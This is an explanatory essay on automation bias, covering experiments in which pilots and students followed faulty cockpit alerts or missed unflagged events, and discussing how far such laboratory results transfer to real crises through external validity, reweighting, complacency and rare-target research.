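# From laboratory to crisis: how far experiments on automation bias predict real behaviour

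## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Examples include a pilot who acts on a cockpit warning without looking at the engine instruments and a doctor who accepts a program's reading of a scan without studying the scan. The habit saves time and does no harm when the machine is right, but it leads the user to repeat the machine's mistakes. Psychologists working on aviation described the tendency in the 1990s, and researchers now use the same term for people who work with AI systems. Most of what they know comes from experiments that last minutes or hours, in which people use an unfamiliar system and have nothing to lose. The worry is about crises, in which people act quickly and at real risk on systems they have used for months or years. Whether the experiments predict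 behaviour in a crisis depends first on what they measure.

In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick published an experiment with airline pilots. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the crew-alerting system, a screen that reports engine faults, falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots could have checked five other indicators of a fire, which the researchers had reminded them of while they prepared for the flight. Virtually all of the pilots still shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. When pilots described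 how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to remember signs that they would have expected to see but that had not been there.

The false memories show that interviews and questionnaires are a poor guide to automation bias. If the researchers had only asked pilots how they decide whether to shut down an engine, they would have heard a sensible rule. If they had asked what the pilots had checked on this flight, some pilots would probably have described, in good faith, signs they had never seen. Researchers therefore measure automation bias by what people do when the machine is wrong.

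### The terms

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, defined automation bias as the errors people make when they treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a rule of thumb. It is more useful to separate the habit of following the machine from the resulting errors. Someone who always follows its recommendations has the same habit whether or not the machine is right, but when it is right, nobody can tell this person from a careful colleague who checked and agreed. To detect the habit, an experimenter therefore has to make the machine fail or wait for it to fail.

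A decision aid is any system that gives a person alerts, classifications or recommendations, from a cockpit warning to an AI adviser. Its failures can lead to two kinds of human error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks falling oil pressure because no warning lit up. A commission error is following the aid's wrong advice although better information was available, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine did.

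More recent definitions are looser. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the term for over-reliance on automated recommendations. This fits commission errors well but not omission errors, in which there is no recommendation to rely on. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs combined with discounting contradictory information. This assumes that users saw the contradictory information, but many people who follow a wrong alert may never have looked at the gauge that contradicts it.

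Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) make this difference explicit in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*. They call the bias weak when people follow the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence, and strong when people know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. They focus on blame and liken the weak form to negligence. The distinction also matters for predicting behaviour, because a better display might help a person who has not looked at the evidence, whereas a person who has looked and still prefers the machine would need a different remedy.

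The weak form is similar to automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the task warrant. Complacency refers to how people check the system, while automation bias refers to what they decide. A complacent operator may make no errors during a shift if nothing breaks, but an experimenter can still detect the complacency by recording where the operator looks.

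People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice although it is better than the alternative. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) draws much the same contrast with the older terms "misuse", which means relying on automation inappropriately, and "disuse", which means rejecting what it can do. An experiment that counts only how often people follow wrong advice cannot detect disuse, because a participant who ignored all of the machine's advice would get a perfect score.

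Finally, trust is different from reliance. Trust is a person's expectation that the system will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) cites Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, held under uncertainty and vulnerability, that an agent will help one reach one's goal. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the system, checking it or ignoring it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance, especially when a system is too complex to understand completely. However, trust does not fully determine reliance. The pilots expressed limited trust in a lone fire message, yet nearly all of them relied on it. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, but even calibrated trust does not settle what a person will do when an alert appears.

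### Skitka's flight task

In the engine-fire experiment, no comparison group flew the same route without an alerting system, so the experiment cannot show how much of the pilots' behaviour came from the automation. Such a comparison is hard to make for commission errors, since a person without a machine cannot follow its bad advice. It is possible for omission errors, and Skitka describes one in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies.

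Eighty undergraduates took part for course credit, one at a time, in a cubicle with a desktop computer running simulation software from NASA's Ames Research Center. The screen had four parts. At the top right, the student had to follow a drifting circle with a joystick. This task never paused and took up most of the student's attention. At the bottom right, a pink square moved slowly across a map, and each time it reached a red or blue triangle (a "waypoint"), the student had to press the button for that colour, as if radioing in a position. At the bottom left were gauges with red zones. When one gauge entered the red, the student had to press that gauge's button, and when three did so at once, the student had to press a reset button.

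The top left part was reserved for the decision aid. For half of the students, it displayed messages that announced each event and recommended a response. The other 40 got no messages and were never told about the aid.

Skitka gave every student two five-minute practice runs with feedback, then eight flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds each. Together the flights contained 100 events, roughly one every 40 seconds: 22 waypoints, 22 triple-gauge alarms and 56 single-gauge alarms. The aid worked properly on 88 events. It displayed nothing on six, which gave students a chance to make an omission error. On the other six, students could make a commission error by following a wrong directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The failures were spread across the three types of event and across the flights.

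Skitka told the aided students in advance that the aid might miss events or give faulty information, but that their other instruments were always 100% accurate. The measurement depends on this second instruction. In most real conflicts between a warning and a gauge, either might be wrong, so a person who sides with the warning may be making a reasonable choice. In this experiment, siding with the aid against a gauge was a mistake, and Skitka could count it as one without judging anyone's reasoning. When she asked them at the end, all the aided students recalled that the gauges were accurate.

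The scoring was lenient for omission errors because any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event. A response counted as a commission error if it matched what the aid had directed.

Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce (about 41%), while unaided students missed 0.18 of the same six events (about 3%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. (Skitka's discussion reports 65% accuracy for the aided students on these events, but her mean of 2.44 misses gives about 59%.) Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. One student followed none, and 23.1% followed all six.

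Yet the aided students did better overall. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without the aid, a difference that narrowly passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The breakdown by type of event shows how both results can hold. Some of the entries below were calculated by subtraction from Skitka's averages.

| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
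|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed a correct message | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Displayed nothing | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Displayed a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid helped each student respond correctly to about 11 more of the ordinary events, because people overlook many gauges while steering with a joystick. On the 12 events where it failed, students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses each, which left a net gain of about five.

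The same students' errors can therefore be measured in two ways. Errors per decision fell from about 16 in 100 to about 11 with the aid. The error rate given failure, meaning how often people go wrong when the machine is wrong, was 41% for missing alerts and 65% for wrong directives. The first measure is needed to decide whether to install the aid, and the second to estimate what will happen when it fails. Summaries of the study do not always distinguish the two measures. The abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), states that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events the aid failed to announce but not of all 100 events together.

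The five-point gain also depends on the mix of events that Skitka chose. With more failures among the hundred events and the same behaviour, the gain would have become a loss, and with fewer failures it would have been larger.

### Why people do it

Aviation Today interviewed Skitka about the causes of automation bias. The proposed explanations are saving effort, believing that the machine is more likely to be right, and sharing responsibility.

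The simplest explanation for automation bias is effort. Reading four gauges and a map while steering is hard work, and people can avoid it by relying on the aid. As Skitka and her colleagues put it, "Most people will take the road of least cognitive effort." On this account, people follow the aid because they never collect the other information, not because they prefer what the aid tells them.

Skitka tested this with written scenarios that removed the effort of looking for information. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied between choices. Overall, the students did not favour the computer.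 Skitka scored each choice for the computer as +1 and each choice for the gauges as −1, and the average was 0.01. Students went with whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equal. Further scenarios about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor also gave no sign of a general preference for the computer.

Skitka concluded that commission errors, like omission errors, come mostly from a failure to check. The scenarios are decent evidence for that, but they are very different from the flight task. A student who reads "the gauges were correct 80% of the time" on paper gets a summary that pilots don't have in a cockpit. Later laboratory work has also found the two other possible causes: some people had the contradictory information and discounted it, and others looked directly at it without taking it in.

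The effort account does not easily explain the results of the flight task. If the aid saved the students effort, the saving should have shown up elsewhere, but the aided students tracked the moving circle no better than the others did, and they rated the session as equally difficult and themselves as trying equally hard. Perhaps people do not notice small savings of effort. More recent evidence supports the account better. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work.

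In the same experiment people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer errors, which points to the second cause, belief in the machine's superiority. Aviation Today describes the computer as a kind of authority figure, one that people assume to be smarter than they are. Skitka's questionnaire gives this partial support. Among the aided students, those who felt that the aid made them more accurate made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and more commission errors (0.59). Those who thought that the aid often gave wrong directives made fewer of both. (Skitka's text describes this last relation the wrong way round, as though the students with the most faith in the aid had made the fewest errors. Her table of correlations has it as given here.)

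But the students as a group underrated the aid. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and that its directives were right 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. They still followed two out of three of its wrong directives. Exaggerated faith in computers may make automation bias worse, but the bias can evidently occur without it.

The third explanation is responsibility, and it draws on research showing that people pull less hard on a rope, and clap less loudly, when others are doing it with them. Psychologists call this social loafing, and people may treat a decision aid as another member of the team and ease off in the same way. Of all the attitudes Skitka measured, the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints correlated most strongly with commission errors (0.66). The same idea led Mosier and colleagues to test whether making people accountable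 for their decisions would reduce the errors. However, all these correlations come from 39 students who filled in the questionnaire after the flights, and people who have just relied on a machine for an hour may well describe it as having been in charge.

If sharing is the problem, adding a second person might not help. In another of Skitka's studies, 48 students flew the task alone and 96 flew it in pairs, with one as pilot and the other as co-pilot. The co-pilot was supposed to watch for events while working through multiplication problems. Pairs made about as many errors as single students. Telling students that they must verify every directive, or printing the word "Verify" next to each one, did not help either, so evidently the errors did not happen because students didn't know they should check. Explaining what omission and commission errors are, and that people with decision aids tend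 to make them, reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but made no difference to omission errors.

Skitka also suggested that people may simply prefer acting to waiting when they are unsure, whether or not a computer is involved. In the flight task, the aid nearly always recommended doing something, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or doing something else. The car and reactor scenarios supported this explanation. When only one source called for action, students tended to favour acting, whether that source was the computer or the gauges, except where acting carried a personal risk. Some apparent deference to a fire alarm could therefore be a preference for dealing with a possible fire. The engine-fire experiment cannot separate the two, because its false alert called for action and no pilot faced a false all-clear.

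### What such a session leaves out

Skitka's experiment differs from a crisis in many ways. The participants were students who had practised for only ten minutes, had no professional habits to bring to the system and would never use it again. Their mistakes had no bad consequences, and a gauge that a student overlooked went back to normal by itself after ten seconds. The aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, and the students had heard beforehand that it would, whereas an operator in a real emergency may be facing the first serious failure of a system that has worked for years.

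Skitka's students also had clearer information than operators get in an emergency. Their instruments were always right and appeared on the same small screen as the aid, and every event had one correct response, which they had rehearsed. In a crisis, the gauges may be faulty, several alarms may sound at once, and the operator may have to choose between actions that are all dangerous. The students also worked without fear, alone or in pairs, with no superiors, procedures or radio contact.

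The engine-fire experiment was closer to real conditions, since its participants were working pilots using realistic displays, but they too knew they were in a simulator. Neither experiment followed anyone over time. Research on newer technology has the same limitation, as Bengio and colleagues found little that tracks how people's interactions with AI systems change over long periods of use.

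## What it takes to apply a laboratory result to a crisis

A difference between an experiment and an emergency matters only if it is an effect modifier, a factor that changes the size of the effect. Skitka's students probably differed from airline pilots in their taste in music, for example, but nobody would reject her results for that reason. A long list of differences therefore does not prove that the experiment is a bad guide to the emergency.

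Researchers call this the problem of external validity, the extent to which a result holds for people, settings, tasks and times other than those studied. *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from the research network Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP), quotes the textbook definition by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, "whether a causal relationship holds over variation in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes." Researchers can judge external validity only after specifying where they want to apply the result, because a simulator result may hold for a hospital ward on a quiet afternoon but fail for the same ward during a fire.

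Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that most of the literature consists of "threats", or reasons a result might not hold elsewhere. Writers rarely state the assumptions under which it would hold. Pearl and Bareinboim suspect that writers prefer citing threats because it looks prudent and stating an assumption invites criticism. A paper on automation bias that ends by warning that its participants were students has named a threat. It would be more useful to state the assumption that students and pilots check the aid equally often if they are equally busy and know it equally well, because someone could then test it.

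### What a result covers

Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, list six things that can differ between a study and its target: the people or other units, the treatment, the outcome, the setting, the time and the mechanism. In Skitka's experiment, the treatment was a wrong or missing text message, and the outcome was a button press. The mechanism is the process by which the treatment leads to the outcome, and Skitka took it to be mostly a failure to check. If people in emergencies follow wrong alerts out of fear, or because a superior orders them to, an error rate that matched the experiment's would be a coincidence.

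Findley and his co-authors also distinguish two kinds of inference that most researchers treat as the same. Generalising means applying a result to the population that supplied the sample, such as other undergraduates at the same university. Transporting means applying it to a different population, such as airline crews with an engine on fire, which is usually harder. A test of statistical significance addresses only chance variation in the sample, so it doesn't help with transporting a result.

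Differences between the laboratory and a crisis can also interact. Findley and colleagues imagine a survey experiment in Liberia in 2000 on whether an aid programme increases social trust. Its result might hold in a later year or with another measure of trust, but not if both change. Similarly, a finding about students might hold for pilots in a calm simulator and for students under threat, but fail for pilots under threat. Experiments that change one condition at a time can miss such interactions, and in a crisis most conditions change together.

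In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, the economist John List (2026) gives four reasons why a laboratory estimate can differ from the effect in a real setting: the researcher studied the wrong people, used an artificial environment, told participants they were being studied, and included only those who agreed to take part. Recruiting people from the target group removes the first source of error. Studying them in their normal work removes the second, and studying them without their knowledge removes the other two. The engine-fire experiment dealt with the first by using working pilots and probably reduced the second by using realistic displays. To remove all four, an airline would have to send false fire warnings to crews with passengers on board.

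Even a perfect study of automation bias in daily work would show only what crews do on ordinary flights. Applying its result to a crisis would still require extrapolation, and field experiments have the same limitation. List gives the example of a retailer that secretly runs an experiment on its customers in Atlanta in 2026. The retailer learns the true effect for those customers, but a policymaker who needs the figure for Phoenix in 2030 still has to extrapolate from the Atlanta result.

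The technology changes too. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) uses the term "temporal validity" for whether a finding still holds later, and argues that findings can go out of date quickly when the thing studied is changing fast. The aid in Skitka's study displayed short fixed messages, whereas a present-day AI adviser can give reasons and answer objections, which might make its mistakes easier to spot or more persuasive.

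The choice of task also affects the result, even among experiments on the same question. List describes a project in which Huber and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of people to different experimental designs, all meant to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The variation between designs was about 1.6 times the average sampling error. If automation bias is similar, the usual margin of error around Skitka's figure of 65% for commission errors greatly understates how much that figure might have changed with another reasonable task.

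### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says automation bias occurs in crises could mean that it exists there, that it has the same direction as in the laboratory, or that it is the same size.

Automation bias occurs in a crisis when someone follows a machine that is wrong, or misses something it fails to report, although they could have known better. One well-documented case would establish that this happens. A laboratory experiment cannot establish what happens in crises, but it makes such cases more plausible by showing that ordinary people behave this way without much prompting.

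The claim about direction is that when a machine fails, people using it go wrong more often than they would have without it. In Skitka's experiment, students with an aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one did. In a crisis this difference could disappear, because people without an aid might be too overloaded to notice the events either. It could reverse if a missing alert made a suspicious crew look harder. People might also distrust the machine so much that algorithm aversion became the bigger problem. A single accident cannot show which direction the effect took, because nobody knows what the same crew would have done without the machine.

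The claim about size is the most demanding, because it requires people to err about as often when the machine fails in a crisis as they do when it fails in the laboratory. Checking it would mean counting the occasions when people noticed that the machine was wrong and disregarded its output, many of which leave no record.

The engine-fire experiment shows how easy it is to confuse these claims. Nearly all its pilots shut down a healthy engine. This is much better evidence that some crews would do so in a real flight than that nearly all would, which is a claim about size.

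How much a laboratory result needs to establish depends on the decision. A manufacturer deciding whether to add an independent fire sensor may only need to know that crews sometimes obey false alarms. An airline deciding whether to remove the alerting system needs to know the size of the effect, because it has to weigh the errors the system causes against those it prevents. Skitka's aid prevented more errors than it caused because her students were busy steering. A crew already watching the gauges would have less to gain from an aid, so the aid's mistakes could outweigh its benefits even if the crew followed its bad advice no more often than the students did.

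The direction of an effect is easier to establish than its size. Researchers can vary the people, tasks and machines and see whether the aided group always makes more errors than the unaided group when the aid fails. If it does, the same is probably true in a real situation within the range they tested. The inference is weaker for situations outside that range, such as real emergencies, which involve more danger than any experimenter is allowed to create.

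### The reweighting formula

There is a standard method for predicting the size of an effect in a new setting, and demographers have used some form of it for over a century. Pearl and Bareinboim explain it with a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, a researcher can predict the average effect in New York by weighting the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

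Applied to automation bias, the formula is:

E(target) = Σ E(lab, z) × p(target, z), summed over all levels z

Here z is a level of the effect modifier, such as "new user" or "experienced user". If there are several modifiers, z is a combination of levels, such as "experienced user on a night shift". E(lab, z) is the error rate given failure that the experiment found among people at level z. p(target, z) is the share of level z in the target setting, and these shares add up to 1. Σ means adding up the products of these two numbers over all levels. The total, E(target), is the predicted error rate given failure in the target setting.

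Each group's share in the formula has to be its share of the occasions when the machine fails, which may differ from its share of the staff. If new recruits are a tenth of the workforce but work most of the shifts on which failures happen, their share in the formula is well above a tenth.

Suppose an experiment on wrong alerts included both new and experienced users, and we want to apply its results to a control room. All the numbers in this example are invented.

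| Users | Follow a wrong alert in the experiment | Share in the experiment | Share in the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Experienced | 70% | 20% | 90% |

The average error rate in the experiment is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%. For the control room, the same formula gives 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 70% = 67%. Applying the laboratory average to the control room would therefore underestimate the error rate by 21 percentage points.

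The correction can also lower the estimate. If the experienced users had followed only 20% of the wrong alerts, the laboratory average would have been 36% and the prediction for the control room 22%. Readers who are given only the average therefore cannot tell whether it is too high or too low for their purposes. To predict how many errors the machine adds, they would also have to reweight the error rate of people working without it and subtract that rate from the prediction.

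The formula assumes that people at the same level of z behave alike in the laboratory and in a crisis, but applying it does not test this assumption. In this example, this means assuming that experienced users follow wrong alerts as often in a real emergency as in the experiment. If danger changes their behaviour, it must be one of the modifiers in z, and laboratory experiments must measure the error rate under danger.

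The machine can also change the modifier. Suppose z is whether a person is watching the gauges. People may watch them less once they have an alerting system, so a survey from before its installation would give the wrong shares. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the weights must then come from the target setting with the treatment in place, which here means with the alerting system switched on.

### Where the method breaks down

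Most experiments on automation bias test only new users, so there would usually be no laboratory error rate for the experienced users in the example. The new users would still contribute 0.1 × 40% = 4 percentage points to the prediction, but the experienced users could contribute anything from 0 to 90 percentage points. The experiment could therefore establish only that the error rate in the control room lies between 4% and 94%.

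Testing ten thousand more new users would fix the figure of 40% very precisely but leave the range about as wide as before. It is also unsafe to measure people after ten minutes and after two hours and extend the trend to two years, because the trend may level off or reverse. Any narrower prediction has to rest on a theory of how prolonged use affects people. Experienced users will do worse than new ones if each success makes them check less, but better if they learn where the machine tends to fail. The same difficulty arises for mortal danger, because there is no laboratory rate for that either.

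An unmeasured modifier causes a similar problem and is harder to notice. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers record people's language skills but not their age, even though age, not skill, shapes the response to treatment. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same level, so the effect found at that level in one city may not hold in the other.

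Years of use could mislead in the same way if people's behaviour actually depends on whether they have ever seen the system fail badly. In the invented example, suppose that four out of five experienced users in the experiment had never seen a bad failure and followed 80% of the wrong alerts, while the rest had seen one and followed 30%. Together they produce the 70% in the table. If all the experienced staff in the control room have lived through a bad failure, the true rate there is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 30% = 31%, less than half of the 67% that the formula predicts. A researcher who recorded only years of use could not tell from the laboratory data that the prediction was wrong. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim insist that choosing the formula depends on knowing what causes what, and that statistics cannot replace this knowledge.

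### In defence of artificial experiments

Laboratory work can still be useful, because many experiments were never meant to estimate how often people make mistakes outside the laboratory. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, recall the psychologist Douglas Mook's argument that a researcher may want to know whether something can happen at all, rather than whether it usually does. An artificial setting can be better than a realistic one for that purpose.

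List argues that a laboratory experimenter can set the information and choices people have and create the conditions a theory requires, while a field experimenter has to accept most of these as they are. Skitka, for example, could count errors only because the gauges in her experiment were unrealistically reliable.

This control is most valuable where reweighting fails. If predictions about experienced users in danger must rest on theory, an artificial experiment is often the best way to find out which theory is right. For example, Skitka's finding that instructions to verify made no difference is more likely to be useful in a cockpit than the figure of 65%. A mechanism that works in a laboratory may still be too weak to matter elsewhere, so it helps to check how well past laboratory findings have held up in other settings.

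Anderson and his co-authors collected 38 pairs of average effects, one from laboratory studies and one from field studies of the same topic. The correlation between the two was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match, and they concluded that the laboratory "has generally produced psychological truths, rather than trivialities". Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons and found a similar overall correlation of 0.71, but the results differed widely between subfields. The correlation was 0.89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, and 0.53 in social psychology, as Jarrett (2012) also reports in *Do psychology findings replicate outside the lab?*

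Of the 215 effects whose direction Mitchell could compare, 30 reversed in the field, and 21 of those came from social psychology. About 23% of small laboratory effects changed direction, compared with under 3% of large ones. This is mildly encouraging for automation bias, because it concerns people doing a job and Skitka's gap in missed events, 41% against 3%, looks like a large effect.

The size of a laboratory effect is less likely to carry over to the field. A high correlation between laboratory and field effects means that topics with strong effects in one tend to have strong effects in the other, but the correlation could be perfect even if every effect were half as large in the field. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* compared 203 laboratory and field pairs on work-related topics and found that the average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the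 laboratory and 0.14 in the field. Anderson and colleagues' data show a similar drop for social loafing, one proposed cause of automation bias. People working in groups reduced their effort by 0.47 standard deviations in laboratory studies and by 0.25 in field studies, so the effect kept its direction but shrank by almost half.

These averages probably overstate how well laboratory results match those in the field. Anderson and his co-authors acknowledge that they could include only topics that had attracted many studies, and such topics tend to be the successful ones. Mitchell, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, advises judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting". The field studies in these comparisons mostly took place in workplaces, classrooms and other everyday settings, so even a perfect match would not show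 what people do in an emergency.

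## How often the automation fails, in experiments and in use

Experimenters usually make automation fail more often than any employer would accept, because rare failures are expensive to study. Suppose the alerting system in a control room fails once every 120 working hours. A researcher who tested an equally reliable system in one-hour sessions would need about 120 participants to observe one failure and 12,000 to observe a hundred. The sessions without a failure would cost just as much to run and reveal almost nothing about automation bias. The aid in Skitka's experiment, by contrast, failed about once every five and a half minutes.

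Trials of commercial decision aids run into the same problem. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, wanted to know how often people who read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) miss a cancer that their computer aid has also missed. A British trial had collected readings of 180 cases by 50 practitioners, but the aid had missed a cancer in only about 16 of those cases. Alberdi and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the aid had missed.

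*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women in ordinary North American screening. If the aid finds about 90% of them, as an earlier evaluation suggested, it misses a cancer in roughly one woman out of 3,000. The readers in the experiment therefore encountered cancers the aid had missed nearly a thousand times as often as they would at work.

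Several lines of evidence suggest that the failure rate is an effect modifier. People seem to check a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, so experiments with frequent failures probably make them look more watchful than they are at work. If so, researchers cannot apply the laboratory's error rate given failure directly to the clinic.

### The complacency experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

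People whose automated routine had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose routine varied in reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people caught nearly every failure, whether reliability was constant or varied.

The comparison is between steady and changing reliability, which is not quite the same as comparing rare and frequent failures. Some people in the steady condition had a routine that was consistently poor, so they had many failures to learn from. Perhaps a spell of bad performance every 20 minutes reminds people to check the machine, and steady performance does not. Most working systems probably resemble the steady condition, since their reliability seldom changes sharply within an hour. That is a reason to give the 33% more weight than the 82%, although nobody in either condition had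 used the routine for more than two hours.

The result for monitoring alone shows that participants could recognise the failures and missed them because they were busy with other tasks. An operator in an emergency is likely to be busy too, so the condition with several tasks is the better guide. A quiet night shift is harder to match to either condition. The operator has little else to do, as in monitoring alone, but has to keep watching for eight hours instead of 30 minutes.

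### The first failure

An operator in a crisis may never have seen the system fail before. If operators respond worse to a system's first failure than to later ones (a first-failure effect), an average over many failures can hide this. Skitka's 41% figure for missed events covers six silent failures per student, at most one of which could have been the student's first.

Some experiments have found the effect and others have not. It is hard to detect partly because each participant has only one first failure, so an experiment with 40 people produces only 40 yes-or-no observations. If half of them catch the failure, the true rate could plausibly lie between 35% and 65%, and a difference between first and later failures would have to be large to be detectable. Participants may also expect the automation to fail, as Skitka's students probably did after she warned them about the aid.

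Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, examined how expectations about reliability affect people's ability to detect a failure. Participants worked in simulated air traffic control with automation that detected and resolved conflicts, in which aircraft are on course to come too close together. The automation failed only once. The researchers told participants how reliable it would be, so that when it failed, some expected high reliability and others expected low reliability. Those who expected low reliability were better at detecting the failure, although the automation had worked equally well for everyone until then. Participants' trust had also risen as they worked, before the failure occurred.

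Each person experienced only one failure, so this experiment cannot show whether people would have handled a second one better. It does show that expectation alone changes how well people detect a failure. Skitka's warning therefore probably made her students more watchful than operators who have seen years of success and heard no warning. But Bowden and colleagues also point out that operators' expectations are likely to depend on the situation. If a controller knows that the automation struggles in thunderstorms, a storm may prompt the controller to check it more closely. The laboratory figures might therefore overstate how often people miss failures in crises that begin with such a visible sign, though other crises begin with nothing unusual on the screen.

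### When little checking makes sense

The general argument behind these findings is that people check a machine when they expect to find errors. In the laboratory the machine fails every few minutes, so checking often finds one. At work it may fail once in months or years, so people gradually stop checking and are more likely to miss a failure when it happens. If so, experiments understate how often people err when the machine fails, especially for the most reliable machines.

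Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to describing this as complacency. They wrote in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). Someone watching several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, so even a person who divides attention in the best possible way will miss some failures. When a system is very reliable, the best way may include very little checking. To prove complacency, an experimenter therefore has to show that the person checked less often than was sensible, not just that they missed a failure.

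A simple rule shows how little can be sensible. Let p be the chance that the machine is wrong on a given occasion, L the loss that a check would prevent if it is wrong, and c the cost of checking. If a check always reveals the error, checking is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

Suppose that a check takes 10 seconds and an undetected error takes 20 minutes to put right. Checking saves time on average if the machine is wrong more than once in 120 occasions. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 occasions in 100, so by this rule her students should have checked. If a machine is wrong once in 10,000 occasions, somebody who checks every time spends about 28 hours to save 20 minutes. But if an undetected error could destroy an aircraft, L is so large that checking is worthwhile even with an extremely reliable machine.

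*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. It sets out the best way to divide attention and calculates the cost of the strategies people actually use. In this model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored at a higher cost than others, which looks like complacency. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. Whether they appear complacent depends on how the model counts costs. Under the rule above, reliability does affect how much checking is worthwhile, so a model built on that rule would give a different result for the same people.

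Moray and Inagaki are right that operators who sensibly check few alerts should not be blamed, but their objection does not make the laboratory figures a better guide to real behaviour. An operator who sensibly checks one alert in a hundred will still follow about 99 out of 100 wrong ones. The objection does change the remedy, because telling such operators to be more careful asks them to waste their time. A display that cuts the time for a check from ten seconds to one makes it sensible for them to check more often.

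### Rare targets

More direct evidence on rarity comes from research on visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in an X-ray. These experiments often involve no decision aid, but they are relevant because the mistakes people look for when supervising a good machine are also rare.

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Other researchers have repeated the finding many times. One explanation, set out in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything give up on each image sooner and so inspect less of it. Eye-tracking studies of radiologists fit this explanation,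 since in more than a third of missed cancers the radiologist never looked at the area around the tumour.

Adding more people does not always reduce misses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments with people who label data for AI systems. Individuals missed targets more often when targets were rarer, and so did crowds whose judgments the researchers combined. Larger crowds usually missed fewer targets, but they did no better in one condition where only 10% of the items were targets and individuals missed more than half of them, because a majority vote misses a target when most of the voters miss it.

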